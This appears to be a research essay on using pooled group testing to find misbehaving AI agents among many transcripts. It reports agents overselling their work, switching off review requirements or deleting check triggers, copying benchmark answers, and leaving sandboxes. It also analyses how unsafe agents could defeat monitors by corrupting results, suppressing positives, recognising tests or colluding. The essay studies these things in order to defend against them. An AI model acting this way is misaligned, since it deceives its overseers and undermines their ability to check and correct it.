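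Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study. Zhang looked for overselling, where an agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission.

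A language model judged each session against a written rubric and marked some cases as severe, meaning the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its code into the main version of a program. It switched off the requirement, merged the code, and switched the requirement back on. Another agent skipped the automatic checks when it saved work to a separate branch. Under the rubric, this is also monitor evasion, but it is not severe because a person would still review the work before it took effect.

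In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful agent runs on CyBench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The table applies the two-stage formula to the published rates, assuming that a pooled test makes no errors and requires no more resources than an individual one.

| What the researchers counted | Transcripts searched | Share | Best pool size | Tests per transcript |
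|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 4,990 sessions | 1.9% | 8 | 0.27 |
| Severe overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% | 8 | 0.26 |
| Severe monitor evasion, Transluce | 3,671 sessions | 0.0% | 61 or more | 0.033 or less |
| Severe overselling, Transluce | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% | 32 | 0.063 |
| Cheating on CyBench | 464 successful runs | 3.4% | 6 | 0.36 |

The rate for each behaviour was around 2% in SWE-chat and about 1.1% across both sources, although Transluce's summary gives the 2% figure for all 8,600 sessions. Transluce's own sessions contained at most one severe case of monitor evasion, compared with about 95 in SWE-chat. A developer therefore can't safely rely on a rate measured on someone else's agents, even for the same behaviour and the same judge.

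The true rates are probably higher than the measured ones. Zhang counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and found lies of omission hard to detect because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something missing. Many sessions also had no review rules, so there was nothing for the agent to evade. On CyBench, Stein and colleagues found about four times as much cheating as earlier audits had, which suggests that measured prevalence depends partly on how well the auditors search. They left failed runs out of the denominator, and cheating may be more or less common in those runs.

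At any of these rates, two-stage pooling would save more than 60% of the tests if its other assumptions held. Minor misbehaviour is presumably more common, so pooling might save much less for a developer who wanted to catch every skipped check and not only the severe cases.

There is less information about the most serious misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. We can't calculate a prevalence from six reports without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran and how many it monitored. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators test whether a developer's monitors cover every internal use of its agents. If the monitors miss some uses, a rate based on monitored agents may be wrong for the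 rest.

The choice of population matters as much as the choice of behaviour. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face, far above the cutoff of about 31% beyond which two-stage pooling saves no tests. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those 700 were at most about 3.5% of the total, and pooling could have saved most of the tests needed to screen the whole population.

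### Rates per session and per agent

A rate per session can also differ greatly from a rate per agent. Suppose each agent runs 50 sessions, and 1.9% of all sessions contain severe monitor evasion. If a few agents do this in every session and the rest never do, 1.9% of agents are unsafe. If every agent has a 1.9% chance of doing it in each session, independently of its other sessions, about 62% of agents will do it at least once.

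A developer looking for bad sessions faces a prevalence of 1.9% in both cases, but one looking for agents that ever evade monitoring can use pools only in the first. In the second case, finding particular agents would also help little, because all of them are equally likely to evade monitoring again. The developer would do better to change the model or its instructions.

If a random 0.1% of sessions contain severe overselling, about 5% of agents will oversell severely at least once in 50 sessions. As the rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the best pool size falls from 32 to 5.

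### Why copies fail together

The two-stage formula assumes that each agent is unsafe independently of the others. This is unlikely for AI agents, since many are copies of one model. Whatever makes one copy misbehave will often affect other copies with the same instructions, tools and kind of task.

Some of these causes come from the model itself. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. A newer internal model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. Replacing the old model with the new one could therefore change the behaviour of every agent at once.

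Other causes lie in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Stein and colleagues audited 1,264 successful runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well agents work at a computer's command line. They confirmed nine cases of cheating, all among the 364 runs from the top-ranked submission. Its scaffold had loaded a file into the agents' instructions, and for at least two tasks the file contained the correct answer. On one of these tasks, all four successful runs first searched for the answer honestly, then read the file and copied its answer. The roughly 900 runs from six other submissions contained only one attempt to cheat, which failed.

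Zhang's cases were similarly concentrated. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules that an agent could break. Many of the severe cases also involved the same scaffold, which told the main agent to coordinate other agents and not to write code itself. In one session, an automatic check blocked the main agent from making changes directly, so the agent deleted the check's trigger.

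This concentration makes the measured rate less certain. If the 4,990 sessions were independent, the 95% margin of error on 1.9% would be about 0.4 percentage points. But one user contributed about 0.9 points of the 1.9, so a dataset with no such user, or with two, could give a very different rate.

Misbehaviour doesn't always cluster where a developer would expect. The 16 cheating runs on CyBench were spread over 13 tasks and four models. If a developer had pooled those runs by task, most of the positive pools would have contained only one cheating run, and pooling would have saved few tests.

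Grouping transcripts by a feature that is only weakly linked to unsafe behaviour also saves few tests. OpenAI found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain problems with the model's behaviour. Suppose 2% of the transcripts in one half of a developer's collection contain problems, and 1% in the other half. Two-stage pooling takes an average of 0.235 tests per transcript if the developer pools the halves separately, each with its own best pool size, and 0.238 if the developer mixes all the transcripts at random and uses one pool size.

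### Pooling by deployment

When a developer does know what the unsafe agents have in common, pooling can save far more. A deployment is a set of agents with the same model, scaffold and instructions. An agent in a given deployment is unsafe with probability θ, which varies between deployments and averages p.

If the developer fills a pool of g agents at random from many deployments, all of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^g. If all g come from the same deployment, the probability is the average of (1 − θ)^g over the deployments. Because (1 − θ)^g is convex in θ, this average is at least (1 − p)^g by Jensen's inequality. With the same pool size and an error-free test, pooling by deployment therefore never needs more tests on average than random pooling, even if the grouping is unrelated to safety.

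Suppose there are 100 deployments of 100 identical agents, and all the agents in one deployment are unsafe. The overall prevalence is 1%.

| Design | Tests |
|---|---|
| Test every agent | 10,000 |
| Random pools of 100 | about 6,400 |
| Random pools of 10 | about 2,000 |
| Pools of 10 from the same deployment | 1,100 |
| One pool for each deployment | 200 |
| One representative from each deployment | 100 |
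| One representative from each deployment, in pools of 10 | 20 |

With random pools of 10, about 96 of the 1,000 pools contain an unsafe agent, so the developer has to test about 960 agents individually. With one pool for each deployment, only one of the 100 pools contains unsafe agents, so the developer has to test only that pool's members individually. Random pools of 100 do badly because the hundred unsafe agents are spread across about 64 pools.

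Pooling by deployment also avoids most of the dilution problem, as happened when infected family members shared a pool in Jerusalem. Every agent in the positive pool is unsafe, so the monitor doesn't have to find one bad transcript among 99 harmless ones.

*Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* studies group testing for a disease that spreads more easily within communities than between them. It proves that an algorithm that uses the communities needs fewer tests than ordinary binary splitting if the community structure is strong enough.

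For a monitor that reads transcripts, the advantage of testing representatives is larger than the difference in the number of tests. Pooling a whole deployment still requires reading all 100 of its transcripts, so the monitor reads all 10,000 transcripts before any follow-up. Testing one representative from each deployment requires reading only 100 transcripts in total, so when agents are true copies, the developer saves 99% of the reading without a pooled test.

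Clustering also makes the number of unsafe agents harder to plan for. Suppose each of the 100 deployments has a 1% chance of being entirely unsafe, independently of the others. The average number of unsafe agents is still 100, but there is a 37% chance that there are none and a 26% chance that there are at least 200. This matters little for two-stage pooling by deployment, because each extra unsafe deployment adds only 100 follow-up tests. But a one-round design with random pools that can identify at most 100 unsafe agents would fail about a quarter of the time. Infected families overloaded some P-BEST runs in a similar way.

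### When one representative misleads

Testing a representative works only if it behaves like the rest of its deployment. Suppose only ten of the 100 agents in the unsafe deployment are unsafe. A single representative then has a 10% chance of being one of them. The developer would have to test 25 agents from each deployment, or 2,500 in total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one. With error-free tests, pooling would still find all ten in 200 tests, because the developer could run one pooled test on each of the 100 deployments and then test each of the 100 agents in the deployment that came back positive.

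Pooling by deployment is therefore most useful when misbehaviour is concentrated in a few deployments but affects only some of their agents. If it affects every agent in those deployments, testing one agent from each deployment is enough. If it is spread evenly across deployments, pooling by deployment has no advantage.

Agents with the same instructions can behave differently because they have different tasks or find different things while they work. In the ExploitGym evaluation, an agent with an impossible task had more reason to look for ways to cheat than one with a solvable task. Hundreds of agents joined the attack only after one agent came across the Hugging Face credentials and shared what it knew, so a representative tested a day earlier might have shown no sign of misbehavior.

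The developer may also have grouped the agents by the wrong feature. A sample of one session per model might have missed most of Zhang's severe cases of monitor evasion, because those cases seem to have depended heavily on a particular user's rules and a particular scaffold. A sample of one session per user would have included the user with almost half of the cases, but the session sampled might have been one in which the agent followed the rules.

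A developer can check how alike the agents in a deployment are by testing several from one where at least one agent is known to be unsafe. If ten more agents from that deployment all misbehave, testing representatives is probably reliable for that kind of failure. If only one of the ten does, the developer needs a larger sample or a pooled test.

### Misbehaviour that no single agent shows

Every unsafe agent discussed so far has done something wrong that a careful monitor could find in its own transcript. But sometimes the evidence is spread over several transcripts, none of which is incriminating by itself. In an example from Stein and colleagues, someone who wants to hold a victim's files to ransom asks a model for a program that encrypts all the files on a computer and saves the key. In another conversation, the same person asks for a web page that tells the reader to pay one bitcoin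 for the key. A system administrator might have an innocent reason for the first request, and a novelist for the second, but the program and the web page together make up most of a ransomware attack.

Such a campaign does not fit the standard model of group testing, because the pool can be positive even when every member passes an individual test. In two-stage pooling, the developer would find the positive pool, test its members one at a time and clear them all.

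Splitting the pool doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a campaign consists of six transcripts and can be recognised only when all six are tested together. If the developer divides a positive pool into two random halves, all six land in the same half only about 3% of the time. In the other 97% of cases, both halves test negative.

Most random pools would also miss the campaign because they wouldn't contain all six transcripts. Suppose the six are among 600 transcripts and the developer tests random pools of 100. Each pool has about one chance in 53,000 of containing all six. The developer would need about 159,000 pools for a 95% chance that at least one contains all six, compared with 600 tests to check every transcript individually.

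If a pool does contain the whole campaign, a different kind of follow-up can identify it:

1. The developer puts the pool's members in a fixed order and tests the first half. If that is negative, the developer adds more members, and if it is positive, removes some. Repeated halving of the uncertain range finds the shortest starting stretch that tests positive.
2. The last member of that stretch must be part of the campaign, because without it the test is negative.
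3. The developer keeps that member in every later test, drops everyone after it, and repeats the search among those before it.
4. The search ends when the members it has kept test positive without any others.

If a campaign is spread over six transcripts in a pool of 100, each search takes at most seven tests and the whole procedure takes fewer than 50. The procedure works because the developer tests combinations of transcripts instead of individual ones, but it requires a monitor that recognises the campaign whenever all six are present, however many harmless transcripts are tested with them.

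### Searching for campaigns with Meerkat

Stein and colleagues built a system called Meerkat to find such combinations:

1. Meerkat turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. It sorts the transcripts into clusters with similar content, and groups those clusters into larger ones.
3. It gives an AI agent the transcripts, the clusters and a rule in ordinary language, such as that no set of answers may add up to help with a harmful task.
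4. The agent looks through the clusters, compares transcripts that might belong together and takes a closer look at suspicious areas.
5. It reports the sets of transcripts that it thinks break the rule together, and scores each transcript for how likely it is to belong to one.

This resembles pooling by group, because the agent can pass over a large cluster of apparently harmless transcripts without reading each one closely. But the agent chooses what to read next and can compare transcripts from different clusters, which fixed pools do not allow.

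To test Meerkat, Stein and colleagues hid campaigns of about six transcripts in otherwise harmless collections of 120 or 600. Half the campaigns involved cyberattacks and half involved biology. The table gives the average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the campaign's transcripts are at the top of the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.05 in the smaller collections and 0.01 in the larger ones.

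| Campaigns and model | Transcripts | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | Monitor that reads one transcript at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, Qwen3.5 | 120 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Cyberattacks, Qwen3.5 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Cyberattacks, GPT-5.4-mini | 120 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Cyberattacks, GPT-5.4-mini | 600 | 0.30 | 0.14 | – |
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 120 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
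| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 600 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Biology, GPT-5.4-mini | 120 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – |
| Biology, GPT-5.4-mini | 600 | 0.02 | 0.01 | – |

The monitor that read transcripts individually did little better than chance in the larger collections, as expected when no single transcript is incriminating. An agent that could compare transcripts usually did much better. Whether the clusters helped is less clear. According to the paper, Meerkat beat the simpler agent in every setting, but the simpler agent was far ahead in two of these eight comparisons and nearly tied in several others.

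Meerkat's scores fell sharply as the collections grew, partly because average precision tends to drop when the items sought become rarer. AUROC, the chance that a campaign transcript scores higher than a harmless one, does not depend on rarity in this way. With Qwen3.5 on cyberattacks, it fell from 0.97 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. With GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Harmless transcripts therefore made the search much harder for Qwen3.5 but only slightly harder for GPT-5.4-mini.

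More computation helped on a difficult case. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 on one cyberattack campaign in a collection of 600, ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. The ranking was better than chance in one of the ten runs at the lowest level and five of the ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. A developer could repeat the search several times, but would then have to decide which runs to rely on.

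Comparing transcripts helped much less when each violation was visible in a single transcript. On ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass the tests only by cheating, Meerkat with Qwen3.5 scored 0.89 in collections of 100, compared with 0.79 for the individual monitor. On TRACE, another dataset of cheating, the individual monitor was often as good as Meerkat or slightly better. On a test of hidden sabotage, Meerkat scored 0.86 and the individual monitor scored 0.84. A developer looking for ordinary cheating by separate agents therefore has little to gain from comparing transcripts.

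### Violations that appear only in a comparison

Some violations can be seen only by comparing two runs of the same system. Suppose a company's agent gives one customer another customer's delivery address. The reply may look normal, but a developer could find the leak by repeating the request with different data in the other customer's account and checking whether the answer changes. Deliberate underperformance and behaving better under observation can also be hard to detect from a single run, because both are defined by how the agent would have acted in other circumstances.

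*The Oversight Gap* gives a limit on how well any monitor can detect such violations from one transcript. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a violation. The monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity, and it can be no higher than

½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of transcripts. The limit holds because a monitor that approves the set of transcripts A has balanced accuracy ½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)), and P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't exceed TV. If leaked addresses look exactly like correct ones, TV is zero and no monitor can do better than guessing, however capable it is.

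A second run can supply the missing information, but the monitor needs instructions for using it. In experiments with language models up to about the level of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, balanced accuracy was 50.4% when the monitor compared the first run with a second one it had only imagined. It was 90.0% when the monitor had a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two. Newer models might need less instruction, but the limit for a single transcript would still apply.

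This is a kind of pooled test in which the pool is a matched pair of runs. Random pools would be useless, since agents with different tasks give different answers anyway. Even matched runs vary in harmless ways, such as wording. When the monitors compared only the information the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they treated any difference as suspicious, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

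## Agents that act to defeat a pooled test

A virus cannot react to a test, but an AI agent may be able to. Some of the agents in METR's investigation had faked the output of their own commands. An unsafe agent could interfere with a pooled test in at least four ways. It could:

- corrupt some of the results, for instance by altering the records that the monitor reads
- suppress the positive result of any pool it belongs to
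- behave well whenever it recognises a test
- collude with other unsafe agents, so that the results point to nobody or to an innocent agent

Sometimes the developer can overcome this interference with more tests. In other cases no number of tests is enough.

### Corrupted results

Random errors only moderately increase the number of tests needed, but deliberate errors do much more damage because an attacker can concentrate them on the results that matter most.

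Cheraghchi (2008), in *Noise-Resilient Group Testing*, proved a limit that applies to every design, including those that use earlier results to choose later pools. If up to d agents may be unsafe and the developer runs m tests, no design can guarantee to identify the unsafe agents exactly once an attacker can corrupt m/d of the results. With a hundred unsafe agents and 5,000 tests, that is 50 results, or 1% of them. The proof runs roughly as follows:

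1. Start with a population in which every agent is safe, and make a hundred agents unsafe one at a time. Each change can turn negative results positive but never the reverse.
2. There are only 5,000 results, so the hundred changes together turn at most 5,000 of them positive. At least one of the hundred agents must therefore account for 50 or fewer.
3. An attacker who can corrupt 50 results can reverse the effect of that agent. The developer then sees the same results whether the agent is safe or unsafe.

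Running more tests does not change the percentage. With 50,000 tests, the attacker needs to corrupt 500 results, which is still 1%.

Some designs can be more fragile than this limit suggests. In the earlier design with 5,000 random pools, each agent belongs to about 50 pools, and only about 18 of an unsafe agent's pools contain no other unsafe agent. If those 18 results were wrongly negative, the agent would look safe. In two-stage pooling, each agent belongs to only one pool, so one wrongly negative result would make an unsafe agent look safe.

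The developer can do better by using the pooled tests to produce a list of suspects, instead of identifying the unsafe agents exactly, and then testing each suspect individually. Cheraghchi showed that a number of tests proportional to d log n can produce a list that contains every unsafe agent and a number of safe ones roughly proportional to d. This holds even if an attacker turns a large share of the results into false positives.

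A pooled test does not work if an attacker can make many results falsely negative. If an attacker can turn 100 of the 5,000 results from positive to negative, Cheraghchi's formula implies that any design guaranteed to catch every unsafe agent will, in the worst case, also flag about 500,000 safe ones.

The developer should therefore take particular care to protect negative results. It can check them by repeating some of the tests from a copy of the records that no agent can edit. In the design with 5,000 random pools, about 1,830 pools are truly negative. If an attacker has made another 50 pools look negative, repeating 100 randomly chosen negative tests would expose at least one false result about 93% of the time.

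### Members that suppress a positive result

In chemical screening, some compounds block the reaction that a test relies on, so a pool can test negative even when it contains what the chemist is looking for. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2014) studies a model in which a pool tests positive only if it contains at least one defective item and no inhibitor.

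Xie and Alanwar found that a model's verdict on one text can depend on the other texts in the prompt. One transcript might therefore make a monitor overlook misbehaviour in another transcript in the same pool.

If the suppressing agents are few and separate from the unsafe ones, the developer can find both. Suppose a million agents include 100 unsafe agents and 100 suppressors, and the developer tests random pools of about 6,900. Half the pools contain no suppressor, and half contain at least one unsafe agent, so about a quarter test positive. The three kinds of agent then have different records:

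| Agent | Share of its pools that test positive |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 50% |
| Safe | 25% |
| Suppressor | 0% |

Ganesan and colleagues use these differences to classify the items. If the developer put each agent in 200 pools and flagged those with at least 80 positive results, it would flag about two safe agents and probably miss no unsafe ones. This would take about 29,000 tests, nearly six times the 5,000 that were enough without suppressors.

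The number of tests rises further when suppressors are common. If the r suppressors greatly outnumber the d unsafe agents, finding the unsafe agents takes a number of tests proportional to r log n. Finding the suppressors as well takes a number proportional to (r²/d) log n.

A developer who already has an unsafe transcript from an earlier case can look for suppressors more directly by adding it to every pool as a control. Each pool should then test positive unless it contains a suppressor. This is ordinary group testing with the results reversed, so 5,000 random pools would be enough to find the hundred suppressors. The developer could then remove them and use another 5,000 pools to find the unsafe agents, for a total of 10,000 tests instead of 29,000.

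The control would also expose an unsafe agent that suppressed the result of every pool it joined. It would not expose an agent that hid only the evidence of its own misbehaviour, because the control would still test positive. No pooled design can find such an agent if its presence never changes a result.

### Agents that recognise a test

An unsafe agent that suspects a test might behave well until the test is over. Suppose, for illustration, that an unsafe agent always does this when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of live trials. A live trial would then have a sensitivity of at most 4%. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe before the trial would still have a chance of about 1 in 1,040 after passing it.

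An agent that behaves safely whenever it recognises a test resembles one that misbehaves intermittently, but repeating the test may help much less. If the agent failed to recognise a random 4% of trials as tests, 74 trials would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But if the same unrealistic detail let it recognise every trial, it would pass all 74.

Pooling can make the problem worse in a live trial. Suppose 30 agents share a simulated company network, and each has a 5% chance of realising that the network is simulated and telling the others. The chance that at least one does so is 79%. Such sharing is realistic, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face passed on their discoveries in the same way.

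Two-stage pooling gives agents another chance to notice that they are being tested. If a pool fails a live trial and the developer retests each member in a second live trial, the members may infer that they are under investigation. A one-round design avoids giving this warning, because the developer sees no results until all the trials are over. Reading stored transcripts avoids the problem altogether, because the agents have finished acting before the monitor starts.

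### Collusion and traitor tracing

Film distributors have studied collusion for decades. To find out who is leaking a film, a distributor can divide it into segments, make two slightly different versions of each segment, and give every customer a different combination. The distributor can then trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. But several customers can compare their copies and assemble a new one that matches none of theirs. Traitor tracing is the search for the people behind such a copy.

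A developer can use the same idea to find agents that leak data. The simplest version works with eight agents:

1. The developer labels the agents 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111.
2. The developer writes a decoy file with three invented customer records, and makes a version 0 and a version 1 of each record.
3. Each agent receives the versions given by its label. Agent 011, for example, receives version 0 of the first record and version 1 of the other two.
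4. If an unaltered copy of one agent's file appears on a public website, its three records spell out the leaker's label.

Three records are enough because there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. In group testing terms, each record defines a pool of the four agents that received version 1.

The scheme fails if two agents leak a file together. Suppose agents 001 and 010 compare their copies. Both have version 0 of the first record, so the file they leak contains version 0 there. Their second and third records differ, and they can choose either version of each. They can therefore produce 011, the file that agent 011 received. If they leak that file, the developer would stop an innocent agent and leave both leakers running.

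A decoy with one record per agent would prevent this. Each agent would receive version 1 of its own record and version 0 of the other seven, so two colluders could not produce version 1 of anyone else's record. But they could use version 0 of all eight, and the file would then identify nobody. To resist collusion, a decoy needs more marks and a less predictable way of assigning them.

### The marking assumption

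In the example, agents 001 and 010 could not change the first record because they had both received the same version. This is an instance of Boneh and Shaw's marking assumption that colluders cannot change a mark on which all their copies agree, since they find marks by looking for differences between their copies.

Laarhoven (2013), in *Efficient Probabilistic Group Testing Based on Traitor Tracing*, explains that group testing is a special case of traitor tracing. Suppose colluders always use version 1 of a record if any of them has it. The leaked file then contains version 1 exactly when the group that received it includes a colluder, just as an ideal pooled test is positive exactly when the pool includes an unsafe agent. In group testing, however, the developer knows how a pool's members determine the result, while in traitor tracing the colluders choose that rule and keep it secret.

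This freedom makes the colluders much harder to find. According to Laarhoven, a one-round design needs at least about c log₂ n tests to find c passive unsafe agents in a population of n, when c is small and n is very large. Against the worst possible collusion, the developer needs about 2c² ln n marks.

| Unsafe agents in a million | Tests if they are passive | Marks against the worst collusion |
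|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,800 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 69,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 276,000 |

Both formulas are approximations for large numbers. For a hundred passive agents, the first is somewhat too high, since the counting bound is only 1,470 tests. The ratio between the formulas is about 1.4c for any population size, so ten colluders multiply the number of tests by about 14, and a hundred multiply it by about 140.

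The increase depends on which rule the colluders choose. Laarhoven calculated the minimum number of marks for several fixed rules that a developer might know in advance. Some require only c log₂ n marks, the same as for passive agents. Another, which involves some random choice, requires about 620 marks for ten colluders in a million agents. Knowing the rule helps against weaker rules, but the strongest still requires about 2c² ln n marks.

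Practical decoders for traitor tracing give each agent a score:

1. For each mark, the developer secretly chooses a probability and gives each agent version 1 with that probability.
2. When a leaked file appears, the decoder compares it with every agent's copy. An agent gains points for marks that match and loses points for marks that differ, with more points for the less likely matches.
3. For an innocent agent, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. The leaked file came from the colluders' copies, so they match it more often than chance would predict, and their average score keeps rising as the number of marks grows.
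4. The developer flags any agent whose score passes a threshold.

Laarhoven notes that the probability has to vary from mark to mark, because colluders who learned a fixed probability could use it to defeat the scheme. Ordinary group testing has no adversary, so all its pools can have the same expected size. Laarhoven later described a decoder of this kind that comes close to the 2c² ln n limit for large populations without being given the colluders' rule.

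Even then, the usual guarantee is only that the developer catches at least one colluder. An agent that joined the group but contributed nothing to the leaked file leaves no trace in it. If the leak continues, the developer can remove each agent as soon as its score passes the threshold and send new marks to the rest. According to Laarhoven, adaptive schemes like this can catch all the colluders with a number of marks that still grows as c² log n.

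Tracing a leak this way is impractical for a conspiracy as large as the one in July 2026. The formula gives about 10 million marks for a leak by 700 colluders among 30,000 agents, which is more than any plausible decoy file could contain.

The marking assumption is also essential. If colluders could change every mark, any group of them could produce the same file, and it would contain no information about who had leaked it. Similarly, if unsafe agents can make every pool look clean, any pooled test will give the same results as it would for a safe population, and neither more tests nor a better decoder will help.

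### Looking for signs of coordination

Colluders may reveal themselves when they coordinate. In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied teams of five language-model agents that answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Two agents in each team were hostile and tried to make the team choose a wrong answer. When they worked together, they succeeded on 43% to 54% of questions on average, depending on the model and strategy, compared with 27% to 47% when they acted independently.

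The defence has three stages. An auditor first records which agents support or question each other, and looks for suspicious patterns such as a small group whose members keep endorsing one another. The system then gives the suspects bait questions, chosen because known hostile and honest agents answered them differently. Finally, it cuts off messages from any agent exposed this way. The system detected hostile agents with up to 88% accuracy.

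The bait questions go to individual agents, so this is not a pooled test. Pooling would have saved no tests in these teams, because 40% of the agents were hostile. But the first stage uses information about relationships between agents, which a test of separate transcripts would miss. A developer could use that information to decide which agents to examine together. Tao and colleagues assumed that hostile agents could send misleading messages but could not alter the system's code or records. They did not test the system on agents that recognised the bait.

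### Pooled tests for hostile machines

Engineers have tried pooled tests on several kinds of hostile machines and users. In most of these studies, the hostile machines and users misbehave but do not try to defeat the test.

FedGT, the system for finding saboteurs in federated learning, is the best-documented example. In the main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues had 15 participants, called clients, train an image classifier together. They put the clients in eight overlapping groups of four, and up to five clients were malicious. The server sorted the groups' combined models into clusters, measured their accuracy on 100 images, and treated the most accurate cluster as clean. The decoder then identified clients as malicious, and the server excluded them from the rest of the training.

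In one experiment, the malicious clients labelled pictures of horses as deer. The table shows how often the final classifier made the same mistake.

| Malicious clients | No defence | FedGT | Server told which clients are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

FedGT removed most of the sabotage's effect even though about 9% of its group tests gave the wrong result. It also excluded some honest clients, which reduced the classifier's overall accuracy. With five malicious clients, accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without a defence and 80.5% when the server knew which clients to exclude. A second version of the decoder excluded fewer honest clients but removed less of the sabotage's effect, with an error rate of 18.6% for five malicious clients.

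When five of 15 clients are malicious, prevalence is 33%, which is too high for two-stage pooling to save tests, but the groups were mainly meant to protect privacy. The design also needs at least one group with no malicious clients for comparison, and Xhemrishi and colleagues accepted up to a 20% chance that five malicious clients would contaminate all eight groups.

The malicious clients in these experiments could coordinate their sabotage, but they all mislabelled their data in the same way and did nothing to hide the effect from the group test. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that the server could publish the group assignments for transparency, which would be risky if clients might adapt to them.

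*Behavior-Aware Efficient Detection of Malicious EVs in V2G Systems* (2024) applies group testing to electric cars that charge when demand is low and return power to the grid when it is high. The operator tests a group by changing which cars are connected and measuring the total power at a substation. If the total is abnormal, at least one car in the group is not supplying what its driver promised. The design chooses groups using predictions of each driver's behaviour, but uses Hwang's splitting method for drivers whose predicted risk is so low that a mistake would have serious consequences.

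The researchers simulated 100,000 charging sessions, based on real data from 2019 to 2021, and tested the connected cars every hour. Group testing used between 36% and 80% fewer tests than checking each car. In the busiest hour, it needed about 590 tests for 2,490 cars. But "malicious" means only that a driver was more than two hours off schedule, and the model assumes that drivers act independently and don't try to avoid detection. The result therefore shows how well group testing finds unreliable drivers, but doesn't show whether it would withstand an adversary.

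Group testing may be better suited to denial-of-service attacks, in which hostile clients flood an internet service with requests. *Optimal Nested Test Plan for Combinatorial Quantitative Group Testing* (2014) cites two early proposals, *Live baiting for service-level DoS attackers* by Khattab and colleagues (2008) and *On detection of malicious users using group testing techniques* by Thai and colleagues. In such a design, the service divides its capacity into many small shares, assigns each client to several of them, and looks for overloaded shares. With a million clients and a hundred attackers, the random design described earlier would need about 5,000 shares. An attacker can avoid overloading its shares only by sending fewer requests, which reduces the harm it does.

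Attackers are harder to find when they respond to the other members of their pool. The Tor network hides who is communicating with whom by sending traffic through a chain of relays, called a circuit. Hostile relays can break circuits they cannot spy on, so that users reconnect until they get one the attackers can watch. A circuit with one hostile relay may therefore fail, while a circuit with hostile relays at both ends works normally. If a detection system treats each test circuit as a pool and a failed circuit as a positive result, adding an unsafe member can turn a positive result negative.

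*Effectiveness and detection of denial of service attacks in Tor* (2011) gives two algorithms that detect such attackers. One is proved correct under certain assumptions about the network and the attacker, and the other worked in simulations based on data from the real network. Both need a number of test circuits proportional to the number of relays, as individual testing would, so they lack the large reduction in tests that group testing offers when unsafe members are passive.

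### Secret pools, real work and consequences

The simplest precaution is to draw the pools at random and keep them secret. For stored transcripts, the developer can wait until the agents have finished, save the records where no agent can change them, and only then draw the pools. This way, the agents' actions cannot depend on which pools they are in.

Secrecy also saves tests, because the developer can use the 5,000 random pools described earlier instead of the 42,411 pools of a disjunct design.

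Random pools also make it hard for a suppressor to protect a particular agent. If 100 of a million agents are suppressors, an unsafe agent has about a 1% chance of sharing a random pool of 100 with at least one of them. In a pool of 6,900, the chance is about 50%, which is another reason to prefer small pools when agents may interfere with the test.

But secret pools don't help against an agent that hides its misbehaviour whichever pool the developer puts it in. They also don't reduce the extra tests needed to handle collusion, because the figure of 2c² ln n is already for marks that the developer assigns secretly and at random.

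Observing real work is a better way to deal with test recognition, because the developer doesn't have to build a convincing imitation of a company if the monitor reads transcripts from a real one. The developer can also use real work to check the trials. Suppose agents misbehave in 20 of 1,000 real sessions but in only two of 1,000 trials with similar tasks. The difference is too large to be chance, so the agents are probably recognising the trials or the trials are unrealistic in some other way.

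The disadvantage is that the developer has to wait for real misbehaviour, which may be rare and may do serious harm before anyone notices it. An agent might also behave well because it suspects that its real work is a test. That is a good outcome while it lasts, but a clean record would then be weak evidence of how the agent would behave if it became confident that nobody was watching.

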